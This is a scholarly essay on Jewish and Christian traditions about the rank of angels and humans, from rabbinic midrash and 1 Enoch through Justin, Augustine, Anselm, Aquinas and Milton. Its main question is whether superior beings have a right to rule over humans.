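Genesis Rabbah, a midrash from Palestine in about the fifth century, has gentler versions. Some of them appear in *Angels and Humans*, a set of readings from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. According to Rabbi Simon, the angels split into parties. Love wanted God to create Adam because humans would do loving things, but Truth objected that they would be full of lies. Righteousness was in favour and Peace was against. God threw Truth to the ground. Rav Huna adds that God made Adam while the angels were still arguing, then told them there was nothing left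 to discuss.

In Rabbi Hanina's account, God tells the angels about the righteous people who will descend from Adam but not about the wicked. Hanina explains that if God had mentioned the wicked, the quality of justice would not have allowed him to create Adam. This account concedes far more to the angels than Rab's does, because God would have no reason to hide the facts from them if their objection didn't matter.

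Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer, a work from around the eighth century, is unusual because a human beats the angels at an intellectual task. God asks the angels to name the creatures he has made, and they can't, but Adam names them all. The angels conclude that they will never overcome him unless he sins, so they plot to make him sin.

### Who should have the Torah?

Rabbi Joshua ben Levi's story about Moses, in tractate Shabbat (88b–89a), contains a longer argument over the same psalm. Hadran's *Righteous Human Beings are Better than Angels* (2025), a study sheet from an organisation that teaches Talmud to women, includes the whole text. When Moses goes up to heaven, the angels ask God what "one born of a woman" is doing among them. God answers that Moses has come for the Torah. The angels protest that God kept this treasure hidden for 974 generations before he created the world. (Psalm 105 mentions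 a word that God commanded to a thousand generations, and Moses belonged to the twenty-sixth, which leaves 974.) They ask "What is man?" again, and quote the opening of Psalm 8, which places God's majesty above the heavens, to argue that the Torah should stay in heaven.

God tells Moses to answer the angels himself. Moses is afraid that they will burn him with their breath, so God lets him hold on to the throne. Moses then goes through the Ten Commandments. They begin with God saying that he brought his people out of Egypt, so Moses asks the angels whether they were ever slaves to Pharaoh. He asks whether they do any work they need to rest from on the Sabbath, and whether they have parents to honour. For murder, adultery and theft, he asks whether there is any jealousy among them, or any inclination to evil. The angels give in at once. They quote the last line of Psalm 8, which repeats the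 first but leaves out the heavens. Each becomes Moses' friend and gives him something, and the Angel of Death tells him how to stop a plague with incense.

Moses argues that humans need the Torah more than angels do, not that humans are better. The argument is strong for the commands against theft and murder but weaker for the command to have no other gods, which an angel could surely keep. It also leaves all the angels' advantages intact. *Receivers’ Advantages over Doers*, on Yeshiva.co, condenses a commentary in which Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook explains the angels' shock at seeing Moses. In Kook's account, angels act quickly, accurately and with pure intentions, while Moses is a material creature who is acted upon.

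The rabbis also used the idea to decide questions of law. In tractate Berakhot (25b), they discuss whether a man may recite the Shema, the central Jewish declaration of faith, when no clothing separates his genitals from his heels. Rava allows it because "the Torah was not given to the ministering angels", so its laws must be ones that people with bodies can keep.

Some rabbis held that heaven had no further part in interpreting the Torah once humans had received it. In a story in tractate Bava Metzia (59b), Rabbi Eliezer is outvoted on a point of purity law, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven," and the majority's ruling stands. An angel who knew the law better than the scholars presumably could not overrule them either, since even God's own voice could not.

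### How the righteous compare

Rabbi Johanan says in Sanhedrin 93a that the righteous are greater than the ministering angels. He bases this on Daniel 3, where Nebuchadnezzar throws three Jews into a furnace and then sees four figures in the fire. The king mentions the three men before the fourth figure, an angel who looks "like a son of the gods". The order in which the startled king lists the figures is poor evidence of their rank. In the Jerusalem Talmud (Shabbat 6:10), the three men walk ahead of the angel and hold back the fire for him. The same passage says that God will one day seat the righteous closer to himself than the angels, who will have to ask them what God has taught.

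Other sayings compare Israel as a whole with the angels. In a passage from tractate Hullin (91b), in Hadran's *Humans and Angels for REPOST Chullin 91b* (2026), Israel sings to God whenever it likes, while the angels sing only once a day or, according to some rabbis, once a week, once a year or once in all eternity. The angels may not begin singing in heaven until Israel has sung on earth. Midrash Tannaim, a commentary on Deuteronomy, says that God loves Israel more than the angels, because the Bible calls both God's children but in Exodus 4:22 God calls Israel his firstborn.

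These sayings are about merit and affection, and none of these rabbis says that the righteous are stronger or more intelligent than angels. The rabbis also still treat angels as a standard. A midrash on Numbers, for example, compares a priest to an angel while he is teaching Torah and to an animal when he is not. The scholar Mika Ahuvia, whom Hadran quotes, argues that the rabbis ultimately modelled themselves on God and not on the angels. That argument fits the stories about Adam and Moses but fits the midrash about the priest less well.

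### Prayer goes to God

The rabbis therefore taught that nobody in trouble should call on an angel. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Berakhot.9*, Rabbi Yudan contrasts God with a Roman patron, a powerful man who protected his dependants. A dependant who needs help must stand at the gate and call a slave to announce him, and the patron may or may not see him. God tells people in trouble to cry "neither to Michael nor to Gabriel" but to him, and he will answer at once.

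Yudan's comparison belongs to a long sermon on how near God is. The preachers calculate that each heaven is five hundred years' walk from the next, then point out that God hears even a prayer whispered behind a pillar in the synagogue. Angels also help people in this sermon. One shuts the lions' mouths for Daniel, and another takes on the appearance of Moses and lets Pharaoh's men arrest it while the real Moses escapes. The rule is that people should ask God for help, even when an angel will bring it.

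Rules like this usually forbid something people were already doing. Meir Bar-Ilan, in an article reposted by the Orthodox Outlet for Dogmatic Enquiries, finds that prayers to angels continued after the prohibition. In one of his examples, the community of Israel addresses the angels who watch over the gates of prayer.

The best-known case is *Machnisei Rachamim*, a hymn for the penitential season that asks the angels of mercy to bring Israel's prayers before God. Maimonides had made the worship of God alone the fifth of his thirteen principles of faith, and according to Jewish Vues, he considered prayer to angels both heretical and unnecessary. Kotzk Blog's *104 praying to angels* (2016) describes how later rabbis handled the hymn. The Maharal of Prague kept it but changed the words. The Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century, removed it from his prayer book.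 The Chatam Sofer, a Hungarian rabbi, let his congregation recite it while he drew out the preceding prayer.

Defenders of the hymn can say that it asks the angels only to deliver a prayer and leaves God to grant it. This difference is real, but Yudan's slave at the gate also only delivers messages, and Yudan says we can do without him. Chaim Ingram reports a stronger objection, that angels have no free will and no independent power to bless. This argument led some rabbis to drop the verse of the Sabbath hymn *Shalom Aleichem* that asks angels for a blessing of peace. If that is right, a person who prays to an angel is asking for something it cannot decide to give.

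The Haggadah, the text that Jewish families read at the Passover meal, applies the same principle to the past. It says that God brought Israel out of Egypt "not by an angel", a seraph or a messenger, but in person. It cites Exodus 12:12, where God says that he will pass through Egypt and strike the firstborn. Yet a few verses later there is a "destroyer" at the Israelites' doors, and in Numbers 20:16 Moses says that God "sent an angel" and brought them out. The medieval commentator Rashi explains that this angel was Moses, a human messenger. His reading resolves the difficulty in Numbers but doesn't account for the destroyer. The Haggadah's claim makes more sense as a statement about whom to thank for the exodus than as a full account of who was present.

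### Metatron

Angels could also mislead people by looking too important. The Talmud's main example is Metatron, a heavenly scribe whom some Jewish mystics identified with Enoch, the man in Genesis who "walked with God" and disappeared. Andrei Orlov notes that an Aramaic translation of Genesis gives Enoch a scribe's title that does not appear in the earlier Enoch books.

Tractate Hagigah (15a), which Sefaria's *The ''other'' rabbi* reproduces, tells how Elisha ben Abuyah, a second-century sage, saw Metatron in heaven. Metatron had permission to sit while he wrote down Israel's merits. Elisha had learned that nobody sits in heaven, so he wondered whether there were "two authorities" in charge of the world. The heavenly court took Metatron out, gave him sixty lashes of fire and asked him why he had not stood up when he saw Elisha coming. It then allowed him to erase Elisha's merits. The Talmud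 calls Elisha Aher, "the other one", because he became a heretic.

Metatron had permission to sit and had not claimed to be a god. His fault was letting a visitor draw the wrong conclusion when he could have prevented it by standing up. The rabbis hold a commissioned angel responsible for how its authority looks as well as for how it uses it. They are less careful in having Metatron then revise the visitor's record, because he had just been flogged on the visitor's account and was unlikely to judge him fairly.

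Other Jews thought much more highly of Metatron. In 3 Enoch, a mystical book, he has a throne and a crown, and God calls him "the lesser YHWH". According to *Enoch’s Walk with God Ends Badly in Babylonia*, an essay on TheGemara.com, the historian Peter Schäfer thinks this exalted Metatron developed late, among the Jews of Babylonia. If he is right, the rabbis who told the story of the lashes were correcting their neighbours. Kister (2013), in *Metatron, God, and the ‘Two Powers’*, also reads the story as part of an argument with people who believed in a second power beside God.

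### The angel who must be obeyed

The hardest text for anyone who wants to deny angels all authority is Exodus 23:20–21, where God commands Israel to obey the angel who bears his name and not to rebel against it, because it will not pardon them. In Sanhedrin 38b a heretic uses these verses against Rabbi Idith. He begins with Exodus 24:1, where God tells Moses to "come up to the LORD" when one would expect "come up to me". Idith answers that the speaker was Metatron, who shares his master's name. The heretic replies that we should then worship Metatron.

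Idith answers that the verse forbids it. The Hebrew for "do not rebel against him" sounds like "do not exchange", so he reads God as saying "exchange Me not for him". The heretic then asks why God says the angel will not pardon anyone if it has no power to pardon. Idith replies that Israel refused to accept this angel even as a messenger, and cites Moses' plea in Exodus 33:15 that God either come himself or not send them on.

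The pun is ingenious, but only a reader already worried about a second god would read the verse that way, and it does not change the plain command to obey. Idith's second answer has more support. In Exodus 33, after the people have worshipped a golden calf, God does offer an angel in place of his own presence, and Moses treats the offer as a punishment.

Rashi and Maimonides keep the command in Exodus to obey the angel but limit what it requires. Rashi says the angel cannot pardon because it is a messenger and does only what God sent it to do. Maimonides, in the *Guide of the Perplexed* (II.34), thinks the angel would speak to a prophet, and most Israelites would obey it by listening to the prophet. The next verse supports both readings. God promises to fight Israel's enemies "if you listen to his voice and do all that I say", which treats the angel's voice and God's commands as the same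 thing. The angel therefore has real authority, but would lose it if it said something different from God.

### Saadia, Ibn Ezra and Maimonides on human rank

Medieval Jewish philosophers asked whether humans rank above angels by nature, a question the rabbis had mostly left open. Saadia Gaon (882–942), who headed one of the great academies in Babylonia, ranked humans highest in creation. In his *Book of Beliefs and Opinions* he argues that the most valuable part of a natural thing is in the middle, like the kernel in a nut, the yolk in an egg and the heart in the chest. Because the earth is in the middle of the heavens, he concludes that the purpose of creation must be on earth. That purpose must be humans, he reasons, since soil and water are lifeless and animals cannot reason. He isn't troubled by how small humans are, because the human soul is wider than heaven and earth if it can know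 them both.

Abraham ibn Ezra, a twelfth-century Spanish poet and biblical commentator, tells readers of his commentary on the start of Genesis to disregard Saadia's claim that humans are nobler than angels. He says that the noblest humans are the prophets, and that Joshua, a prophet, fell on his face before an angel and called himself its servant. This is better evidence than Saadia's comparisons with nuts and eggs, but Joshua may have bowed out of respect for God, as a man bows to a king's envoy, because he had just learned that the stranger commanded God's army.

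Maimonides also places angels far above humans, and he rejects Saadia's starting assumption. In the *Guide* (I.72) he writes that the heart sits in the middle of an animal, but that in the universe the nobler parts surround the less noble ones. By that rule, the earth is in the middle because it is the least noble part.

In *Guide* III.13 Maimonides denies that the universe exists for the sake of humans at all, although he had said in an early work that everything below the moon does. He argues that even if the world exists for humans and humans exist to worship God, we can still ask what the worship is for, since it adds nothing to God. If it is for our own perfection, we can ask what our perfection is for. The questions end only when we answer that God willed it, and we may as well say that about each thing from the beginning. Genesis says that God set the stars in the sky to light the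 earth, but Maimonides thinks this describes a benefit we get from the stars, not their purpose. He compares someone who believes that the stars exist for us to a townsman who is protected from burglars by the king and concludes that the king exists to guard his house.

Maimonides shows that purposes have to end in God's will, but this does not rule out a special place for humans, since God could have willed a universe made for our benefit. He has a stronger reason to doubt that the universe exists for us. He thinks that humans are the best of the creatures made from earthly matter but very poor things beside the heavenly spheres and the separate intellects that move them, which makes it hard to believe that those greater beings exist for our sake.

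### How honouring God's ministers became idolatry

Although Maimonides ranked angels this high, he thought idolatry began when people honoured creatures of high rank. At the start of the *Laws of Idolatry*, in his legal code the *Mishneh Torah*, he describes a mistake people made in the time of Enosh, Adam's grandson. They reasoned that God had created the stars and spheres to govern the world, set them on high and given them a share of honour. They thought God would want people to honour these ministers who served in his presence, as a king wants his subjects to honour his ministers, because it honours him. So they built temples to the stars, brought them sacrifices and bowed down to them to please God.

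After a long time, false prophets claimed that God had commanded the worship of a particular star, and they made images of it. Others said that the star itself, or an angel, had told them how to serve it. Eventually ordinary people knew only the images, and their priests thought nothing was higher than the stars. Only a few people, such as Noah, remembered God until Abraham worked out for himself that something must be turning the heavens.

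Maimonides agrees with Enosh's generation about most of the facts, including that the spheres are intelligent and that God governs the earth through them. But he denies that their high office gives us a duty to honour them. In the next chapter he forbids the worship of any angel, sphere or star, even by someone who knows that the LORD is God. He can therefore rank humans very low and still hold that they owe no worship to the creatures above them.

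Maimonides' claim that idolatry began in Enosh's time is unlikely as history. Genesis 4:26 says only that people then began to call on God's name, and the rabbis found idolatry in the verse by reading "began" as "profaned". Most historians think that belief in many gods came before belief in one. Maimonides' account of how idolatry could arise is much more convincing than his date for it, because each generation goes only a little further than the one before in honoring God's ministers. Jubilees had already blamed the spirits over the nations for leading them astray, but in Maimonides' version the stars and angels do nothing wrong, and humans talk themselves into idolatry.

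### Angels who stand and humans who walk

Jews stand with their feet together for the main daily prayer. In the Jerusalem Talmud (Berakhot 1:1), one rabbi says they do this to be like angels, whose legs are straight in Ezekiel's vision, and another explains that angels have no joints. Daniel calls angels "those standing". These rabbis treated standing still as something to copy, but later Jewish teachers found a different advantage for humans in this detail about angels' legs.

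Hasidic teachers, especially Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), the founder of the Chabad movement, treated an angel's fixed place as a limitation. They drew on Zechariah 3:7, where an angel tells the high priest Joshua, on God's behalf, that if he keeps God's ways he will have *mahlekhim* among those who are standing there. The word is obscure and may mean a right of access to the heavenly court, but it comes from the verb "to walk", and the Hasidic teachers took it to mean that humans walk while angels stand. In their reading, an angel serves God at the level where God placed it, while a human soul comes down into a body, struggles with appetites, keeps commandments, and can rise above where it started.

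This is a lot to infer from one obscure noun, and Zechariah was probably promising Joshua access to God's court. But it fits what Moses told the angels, that they have no evil inclination to overcome. It also allows an angel to remain wiser than a person for that person's whole life. Walking does not always take a person upwards, either. When Rabbi Pappias said that Adam had become like one of the ministering angels, Rabbi Akiva told him to stop. Akiva said that God had set a path of life and a path of death before Adam, and that Adam chose the path of death.

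## The view that rule by higher creatures is usurped

Many Jews and Christians before Maimonides blamed angels for idolatry, whereas he blamed the people who honoured stars and angels that had done nothing to mislead them. These earlier believers thought that when higher creatures rule humans as masters, either God never gave them any office over humans or they have abused the one he gave them. Writers who take this view can accept that the rulers are stronger and more knowledgeable than their subjects, since a usurper can be both.

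The Book of the Watchers, the first thirty-six chapters of 1 Enoch, gives the fullest early version of this view. It probably dates from the fourth or third century BCE and expands a few puzzling verses of Genesis 6, in which the "sons of God" take human wives shortly before the Flood. Most Jews and Christians leave 1 Enoch out of their Bibles, but many early Christians respected it, and the letter of Jude quotes it.

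### The oath on Mount Hermon

In the translation at CCEL, a group of angels sees the daughters of men and desires them. Their leader, Semjaza, fears that the others will back out and leave him alone to be punished for "a great sin," so the angels know the plan is wrong before they begin. To make sure that nobody abandons it, two hundred of them swear an oath on Mount Hermon and call down curses on one another.

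Each angel chooses a wife, and the writer never mentions whether the women agree. Their children are giants, who eat everything that people produce. When people can no longer feed them, the giants eat the people, and then one another. Meanwhile an angel called Azazel teaches men to work metal and to make swords, knives, shields, breastplates, jewellery, dyes and eye paint. Other angels teach spells, astrology and the signs of the sun and moon.

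As people die, their cries reach heaven. Michael, Uriel, Raphael and Gabriel look down, see the bloodshed and take the case of the dead to God. They also complain that God sees all this and has not told them what to do about it. The orders God later gives them show that they are strong enough to stop the Watchers, but even during a massacre they won't act without a command.

God then sends Uriel to warn Noah about the Flood. Raphael ties Azazel hand and foot and buries him under jagged rocks in the desert. Gabriel sets the giants to kill each other, and Michael binds Semjaza and his followers under the earth for seventy generations, until the last judgement. But evil spirits come out of the dead giants and go on tormenting people until that judgement.

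The Watchers are too ashamed to speak to God, so they ask Enoch, a human scribe, to write a petition for them. God rejects it and tells Enoch to remind them that they should intercede for humans, not humans for them. Enoch says God created him with the power to reprimand the Watchers. He ranks far below them, but he delivers their sentence because God told him to.

### Forbidden marriage and forbidden teaching

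The Book of the Watchers combines two accounts of what the angels did wrong. In one, Semjaza's followers sin by marrying. God explains in chapter 15 that he gave men wives because men die and need children, whereas the immortal angels had no such need. Their marriages produce the giants, who do the killing, so humans are simply victims.

In the other account, Azazel sins by revealing secrets that God had kept in heaven, and people use what they learn to corrupt themselves. Azazel has no part in the oath, unless he is the Asael listed tenth among the leaders. He is imprisoned alone, and God tells Raphael to "ascribe all sin" to him, which leaves little blame for Semjaza. An editor probably joined two separate stories, though they are not cleanly separated, since Semjaza also teaches spells.

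The marriages are clearly wrong, because stronger creatures take what they want and their children devour everyone else. The teaching is harder to condemn, because Azazel forces nobody to learn and the four loyal angels admit that people were striving to discover the secrets he teaches. Many of the lessons also look useful. In a later part of 1 Enoch, Uriel explains the movements of the sun and moon to Enoch at length, and nobody objects.

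Part of the difference is that God sent Uriel, whereas Azazel acted without permission. But in chapter 16 God also criticises what the Watchers taught, telling them that they never learned all the mysteries of heaven and that the ones they knew were "worthless". Their pupils could not have found this out for themselves. A teacher who knows far more than his students may still know only part of the subject, and the students will usually find this hard to notice.

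The Watchers do not set up a government over humans in either account. God had given Semjaza authority over the other angels in his group, but the writer mentions none over people. The name "Watchers" may imply some duty, since according to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology they keep watch over humanity in 1 Enoch. Jubilees says that they first came down to instruct people and to do what was right on earth. If so, they had a good commission before they went wrong, and two second-century Christian writers built a theory on that idea.

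### Justin and Athenagoras on an abused commission

Justin Martyr, who taught philosophy in Rome in the 150s, answered critics in his *Second Apology* who asked why God, if he was on the Christians' side, let wicked people persecute them. Justin replied that God had put earthly things under humans and given the care of humans to angels, but that the angels broke this appointment out of love for women and fathered the demons. He wrote that the angels afterwards "subdued the human race to themselves".

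Justin says the angels gained their rule partly through magical writings, partly through fear and punishments, and partly by teaching people to offer them sacrifices, incense and wine. The angels needed these offerings, he says, because they had become slaves to their own desires. They also spread murder, war and adultery. The poets did not know the angels were responsible and attributed these acts to the gods, using names such as Neptune that the angels had chosen for themselves.

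This was useful to Justin because it meant that the Roman religion, which Christians were dying for refusing to practise, was the worship of rebels. His account of the usurpation is still worth taking seriously. In it, God gave the angels the care of humans, and they made themselves masters instead. All their methods depend on human cooperation, since a threat works only if someone gives in to it and a sacrifice needs someone to offer it.

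Intertextual Bible, a website that compares related texts, pairs Justin's chapter with 1 Enoch 19:1, where the spirits of the Watchers lead people to sacrifice to demons as gods. Justin could have taken the detail about sacrifices from that verse, but the idea that angels were given charge of humans must come from elsewhere, perhaps from Jubilees or from the belief that God had put angels over the nations.

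Athenagoras gives a more careful version in *A Plea for the Christians*, written in about 177 to the emperor Marcus Aurelius and his son Commodus. Justin makes it sound as if all the appointed angels fell, but Athenagoras says only some did. In his account, God looks after the universe as a whole, and angels look after its parts. Like the emperors' own officials, some angels are diligent and others are faithless, and nobody could fairly praise or punish them unless they had a choice.

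The worst offender in Athenagoras' account is the angel in charge of matter. Other angels fell in love with women and fathered the giants, but this one became "negligent and wicked in the management of the things entrusted to him". Athenagoras thus treats bad government as a sin in its own right, which a ruler can commit without wanting anything from the people he rules.

In his next chapter, Athenagoras uses this angel to explain why the world looks badly run. He quotes the playwright Euripides, who wondered whether chance or a god governs human affairs, since some people go into exile with nothing while others prosper. He adds that Aristotle denied providence reaches below the heavens. Athenagoras thinks both men saw bad government and wrongly concluded that there was none. In his view, God's order still holds in nature, and everyone receives the same kind of body and mind and eventually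 dies, but the prince of matter and his demons push individuals and nations into disorder.

Scriptural Mormonism's *George W. E. Nickelsburg on Athenagoras of Athens' Acceptance of 1 Enoch* (2022) quotes a scholar who traces some of this to the Watchers. For example, the fallen angels in both books can no longer go up to heaven.

Athenagoras' theory lets him explain evil without a second god, because the prince of matter is only a creature who once held a proper office. The comparison with Roman officials works less well for explaining why the prince has not been removed. An emperor may not know what his governor is doing in a distant province, or may lack the troops to remove him, but neither limit applies to God. Athenagoras even says that God's power would destroy anything that truly opposed him, which makes it harder to see why God leaves the prince in office.

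### The ruler of this world

A German edition of Athenagoras compares the prince of matter with "the ruler of this world" in John 12:31. In that verse, shortly before his death, Jesus says the time has come to drive this ruler out. In John 14:30 he says the ruler has no hold on him. Christians have nearly always taken the ruler to be the devil, but John never explains how the devil came to rule.

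In Luke 4 the devil shows Jesus all the kingdoms of the world in a moment and offers him authority over them in return for worship. He explains that this authority "has been given over to me" and that he may pass it on to anyone he likes, but he doesn't say who gave it to him. Jesus refuses and quotes the command to worship God alone. He does not dispute the devil's claim, and some readers have concluded that he accepted it.

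Irenaeus, bishop of Lyons in the late second century, says in the fifth book of *Against Heresies* that the devil was lying when he claimed authority over the world's kingdoms, as he had lied to Eve. He quotes Proverbs, where the king's heart is in God's hand, and Paul's statement to the Romans that all authority comes from God. He thinks God set up human governments so that fear of them would stop people swallowing each other like fish. He compares the devil to a rebel who seizes someone else's land and harasses the inhabitants, hoping that those who have not heard about the revolt will take him for their king.

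The comparison explains how Irenaeus can call the devil a liar without contradicting John. A rebel who controls a province does rule it, since people there obey him, but he has no right to their obedience. The devil's offer could still be a temptation, because a thief can hand over stolen goods, and Eve was tempted by a false promise.

Irenaeus says that the devil was one of the angels set over the air, which he takes from Ephesians 2:2, and that the devil rebelled because he envied humans. Irenaeus therefore agrees with Justin and Athenagoras that the usurper began with a commission, but he denies that it included the kingdoms of the earth.

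### Did the devil have a claim on humans?

Christians believed that God had freed humans through the death of Jesus, though if the devil was a thief, God could presumably have taken them back by force. Some explained this by saying that God had to deal fairly even with the devil.

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, explained in his *Great Catechism* how the devil came to own humanity and how God recovered it. According to the summary at New Advent, he held that we had "freely sold ourselves to the deceiver", and that God's justice ruled out recovering us by arbitrary violence. Gregory drew on the law of slavery. If free people have sold themselves, a friend wrongs the buyer by attacking him but may offer to buy them back. God therefore let the devil name his price. The devil chose Jesus, whose miracles made him look more valuable than everyone else put together.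 The devil did not notice that God was hidden in the human body, and he swallowed both, as a fish swallows the hook with the bait.

Fisher, in a paper on Gregory's view of Satan, observes that modern writers have almost routinely reviled this theory. They usually object to God's tricking the devil. Gregory replies that the devil had deceived humans first and got what he deserved. But this defence damages the rest of his case. If the devil's fraud entitles God to deceive him, it ought also to cancel the sale that gave him possession of humans, and then God would owe him no payment for them.

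Augustine made the devil's position weaker in book 13 of *On the Trinity*. In the translation at New Advent, he says that God's justice delivered humans into the devil's power "in some sense" after Adam's sin. God did not do this or order it, but "only permitted it, yet that justly". When God withdrew from the sinner, the devil, as the author of the sin, entered. Even then humans remained in God's power, because the devil himself had never left it.

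Augustine thinks God could have beaten the devil by power alone but chose to beat him by righteousness first. The devil loved power and had abandoned righteousness, and people who set their hearts on power imitate him. So Jesus, who had no sin and owed no death, held back his power and let the devil kill him. Augustine concludes that the devil can justly be made to release the people he held as debtors if they believe in Jesus, whom he killed without any debt. Jesus then defeated the devil by power as well, through his resurrection.

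Augustine adds that the proud spirits could once use their lack of flesh and apparent immortality to place themselves above humans and pass for gods. He says they can no longer do so because the Son of God has taken flesh and died in it.

The talk of debts leaves it unclear whether Augustine thought the devil had a rightful claim to humans. If the devil had no right to anyone, it is hard to see why he should have had to lose the guilty for killing an innocent man. Augustine says elsewhere in the same work that the devil possessed humans "as if" by full right, which suggests that he saw the difficulty. A generation later, Pope Leo the Great said less cautiously that the devil had good grounds for claiming his tyranny over everyone.

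### Deserving punishment and having a right to punish

In the first book of *Cur Deus Homo*, Anselm has Boso argue against the devil's claim, which Anselm rejects altogether. Boso begins with the view that "we are wont to make use of", which appears in nearly the same words in a text from the school at Laon. On this view, God would have wronged the devil by taking humans from him by force, because they had freely gone over to the devil. Boso replies that this would be a good argument if either the devil or humans belonged to anyone but God. He describes the devil as a servant who persuaded a fellow servant to desert their master, and as a thief who took in another thief along with the stolen goods. Their master needs no lawsuit to get his own property back.

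Boso then explains why so many people had believed in the devil's rights. They saw that humans deserved to suffer and that God justly allowed the devil to torment them, and they inferred that the devil was acting justly too. Boso thinks this doesn't follow. If one man hits another without cause, and the victim hits him back when he should not avenge himself, the first man deserves the blow but the second is still wrong to give it.

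The same distinction applies to longer punishments. A burglar may deserve two years in prison, but his neighbour may not lock him in a cellar for two years. If the neighbour does, the burglar can complain that the neighbour had no right to take his freedom, though not that he didn't deserve to lose it. The police can free him without paying the neighbour anything.

Boso adds two reasons for thinking that the devil is like the neighbour. The devil torments people out of malice, not love of justice, and God permits this without commanding it. Some people read Colossians 2:14, which speaks of a written decree against humans that Christ cancelled, as a kind of contract in the devil's favour. Boso answers that God made the decree as a judge, so the devil can't enforce it.

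His point about God's permission is important because God can let someone act without appointing him to do so. But even an appointment from God would not have made the devil's conduct just. In Isaiah 10, God sends the king of Assyria to punish Israel, which deserves it, and then promises to punish the king for his arrogance. Unlike Boso's devil, the king had God's appointment, but he still did wrong in the way he carried it out.

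Peter Abelard, who taught in Paris a generation after Anselm, agreed that the devil was at most a jailer. He added that even if the devil had once had some right over humans, he would have deserved to lose it for seducing them. Bernard of Clairvaux, the most influential monk of the time, attacked Abelard and insisted that the devil did have some right. He cited John 19:11, where Jesus tells Pilate that his power comes from above. Yet Bernard also said that the devil had seized this right wickedly, and that the justice in the arrangement was God's, not the devil's. He and Abelard therefore disagreed mainly about whether to call the devil's power a "right".

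*Giving the Devil His Due*, an article on Anselm, proposes that his idea of satisfaction still requires justice even for the devil, and that his rejection of the ransom has hidden this. Anselm does care how the devil loses. In chapter 22 of the same book, he says that God placed the first human in paradise, between himself and the devil, to defeat the devil by resisting temptation. The devil was stronger, lived in heaven and had sinned without being tempted, so a weaker creature on earth would have shamed him by refusing to sin. Anselm thinks the human could have done this easily.

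## Does a superior mind have a right to rule?

Anselm's devil was stronger than the first human and still had no right to command him. Few Jews or Christians have thought that strength alone gives anyone a right to rule. A good angel is a harder case. It understands far more than any human and wishes humans well, so its instructions would usually be right, but whether people would be obliged to obey them is a separate question.

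### The argument from superior intellect

The argument that it would has three premises:

1. A wiser mind knows better than a less wise one what is good for the less wise one.
2. Whoever knows best what is good for others has a right to rule them.
3. Angels are wiser than humans.

If all three are true, angels have a right to rule humans even without an appointment from God.

In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas comes close to arguing that a superior mind has a right to rule. In book III, chapter 78, he says that people who are good at carrying things out need direction from people who are good at understanding, just as the limbs move at the will's command. Chapter 81 applies this to society: people of great understanding "naturally gain control", while people with strong bodies and weak minds seem suited to service. He takes this from Aristotle and adds a line from Proverbs about the fool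 serving the wise. If a fool comes to power by force, or because someone is fond of him, Aquinas thinks the state is disordered in the same way as a man whose appetites lead his intellect.

The argument depends most on the second premise, and Aquinas does little to prove it. His claim that wise people naturally gain control may only describe what tends to happen. In Joseph Rickaby's translation, *Of God and His Creatures*, they "naturally take the command", which sounds more like an entitlement but could still describe how people behave. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to being in charge. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it.

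One of Aquinas's proof texts counts against the premise that superior wisdom gives a right to rule. He quotes Exodus 18, where Jethro sees his son-in-law Moses judging every dispute from morning to evening and advises him to appoint capable men as judges. Their wisdom makes them suitable for the job, but they have no authority until Moses gives it to them. Similarly, in chapter 81 Aquinas wants wise people to advise a foolish ruler, and he does not suggest that they may replace him.

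Aquinas also treats human rule over animals as part of the same order. But he says animals are subject to humans because they have no understanding, whereas humans understand, though less well than angels. In chapter 78 he argues that creatures with intellect should direct the rest because only they control their own acts through free choice. That argument puts humans among the creatures who direct, so he needs a different one to put them under angels.

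The first premise needs qualifying too. Aquinas denies that an angel can see what a person is considering. So an angel could know everything about an illness without knowing whether the patient would prefer a short life at home to a longer one in hospital. A mind can also know what is good for someone without wanting her to have it.

### Satan and Abdiel

John Milton (1608–1674) wrote pamphlets against kings and defended the execution of Charles I, but in *Paradise Lost*, his epic about the fall of the angels and of Adam and Eve, he gives the case for equality to Satan. Satan, one of the greatest angels, cannot bear it when God proclaims his Son king over them. He leads his troops north by night and tells them that although angels differ in power and splendour, they are "equally free", because ranks do not conflict with liberty. He argues that nobody therefore has a right to become monarch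 over beings who are as free as he is, and that angels need no laws because they do no wrong without them.

This is a serious argument, and Milton had used parts of it himself. In *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* (1649) he wrote that all men were born free, "to command and not to obey". Satan ends by telling the angels that their titles show God meant them "to govern, not to serve". But if no angel has a superior, the angels have nobody to govern. Satan's listeners are also there only because he outranks them and ordered them to come, and he lied to them about the reason.

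Only one listener, a seraph called Abdiel, objects. He says that God made the angels what they are, so they cannot dispute with him about liberty. He adds that God has always tried to raise them, and that a king who becomes their head brings them honour. He also argues that even if equals may not rule equals, the Son is not their equal, because God made all of them through him. Satan answers that nobody remembers being created, so the angels must be "self-begot, self-rais'd". This is a poor argument, since nobody remembers being born either. But Satan has seen that Abdiel's case rests on the rights of a maker. No angel made humans, so an angel could not use the same argument to claim a right to rule us.

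When Satan and Abdiel meet on the battlefield in Book VI, Satan sneers at the loyal angels for being servile. Abdiel replies with a more general principle, that serving someone whom God or nature appoints is not servitude. God and nature agree, he says, "When he who rules is worthiest, and excells / Them whom he governs". He defines servitude as serving someone unwise, or someone who has rebelled against his better, as Satan's followers now do. He adds that Satan too is a slave, to himself.

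A good angel might seem to have a claim to rule humans if the worthiest should rule by nature, but "worthiest" cannot simply mean the strongest or most gifted. Satan is more powerful than Abdiel, who has just wondered how Satan can keep so much strength after losing his faith. Abdiel is also discussing a case in which God's command agrees with nature, and he never explains what would follow if God had not appointed the superior being to rule.

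Milton comes closer to answering this question in the last book of *Paradise Lost*, at least for humans. When Adam hears about Nimrod, the first tyrant, he protests that God gave people dominion over beasts, fish and birds, "but man over men / He made not lord". The archangel Michael agrees, but adds that people who let their passions rule them often also lose their outward freedom.

### Augustine on rank and justice

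Adam's protest closely follows Augustine. In book XIX, chapter 15 of *The City of God*, Augustine says that God meant the rational creature made in his image to rule only irrational ones, and that this is why the righteous men of the earliest times were shepherds and not kings. He says slavery came with sin, and notes that the word "slave" does not appear in the Bible until Noah uses it to punish his son's offence. He also reports that the Latin *servus*, "slave", was thought to come from *servare*, "to preserve", because victors in war sometimes spared people they could have killed.

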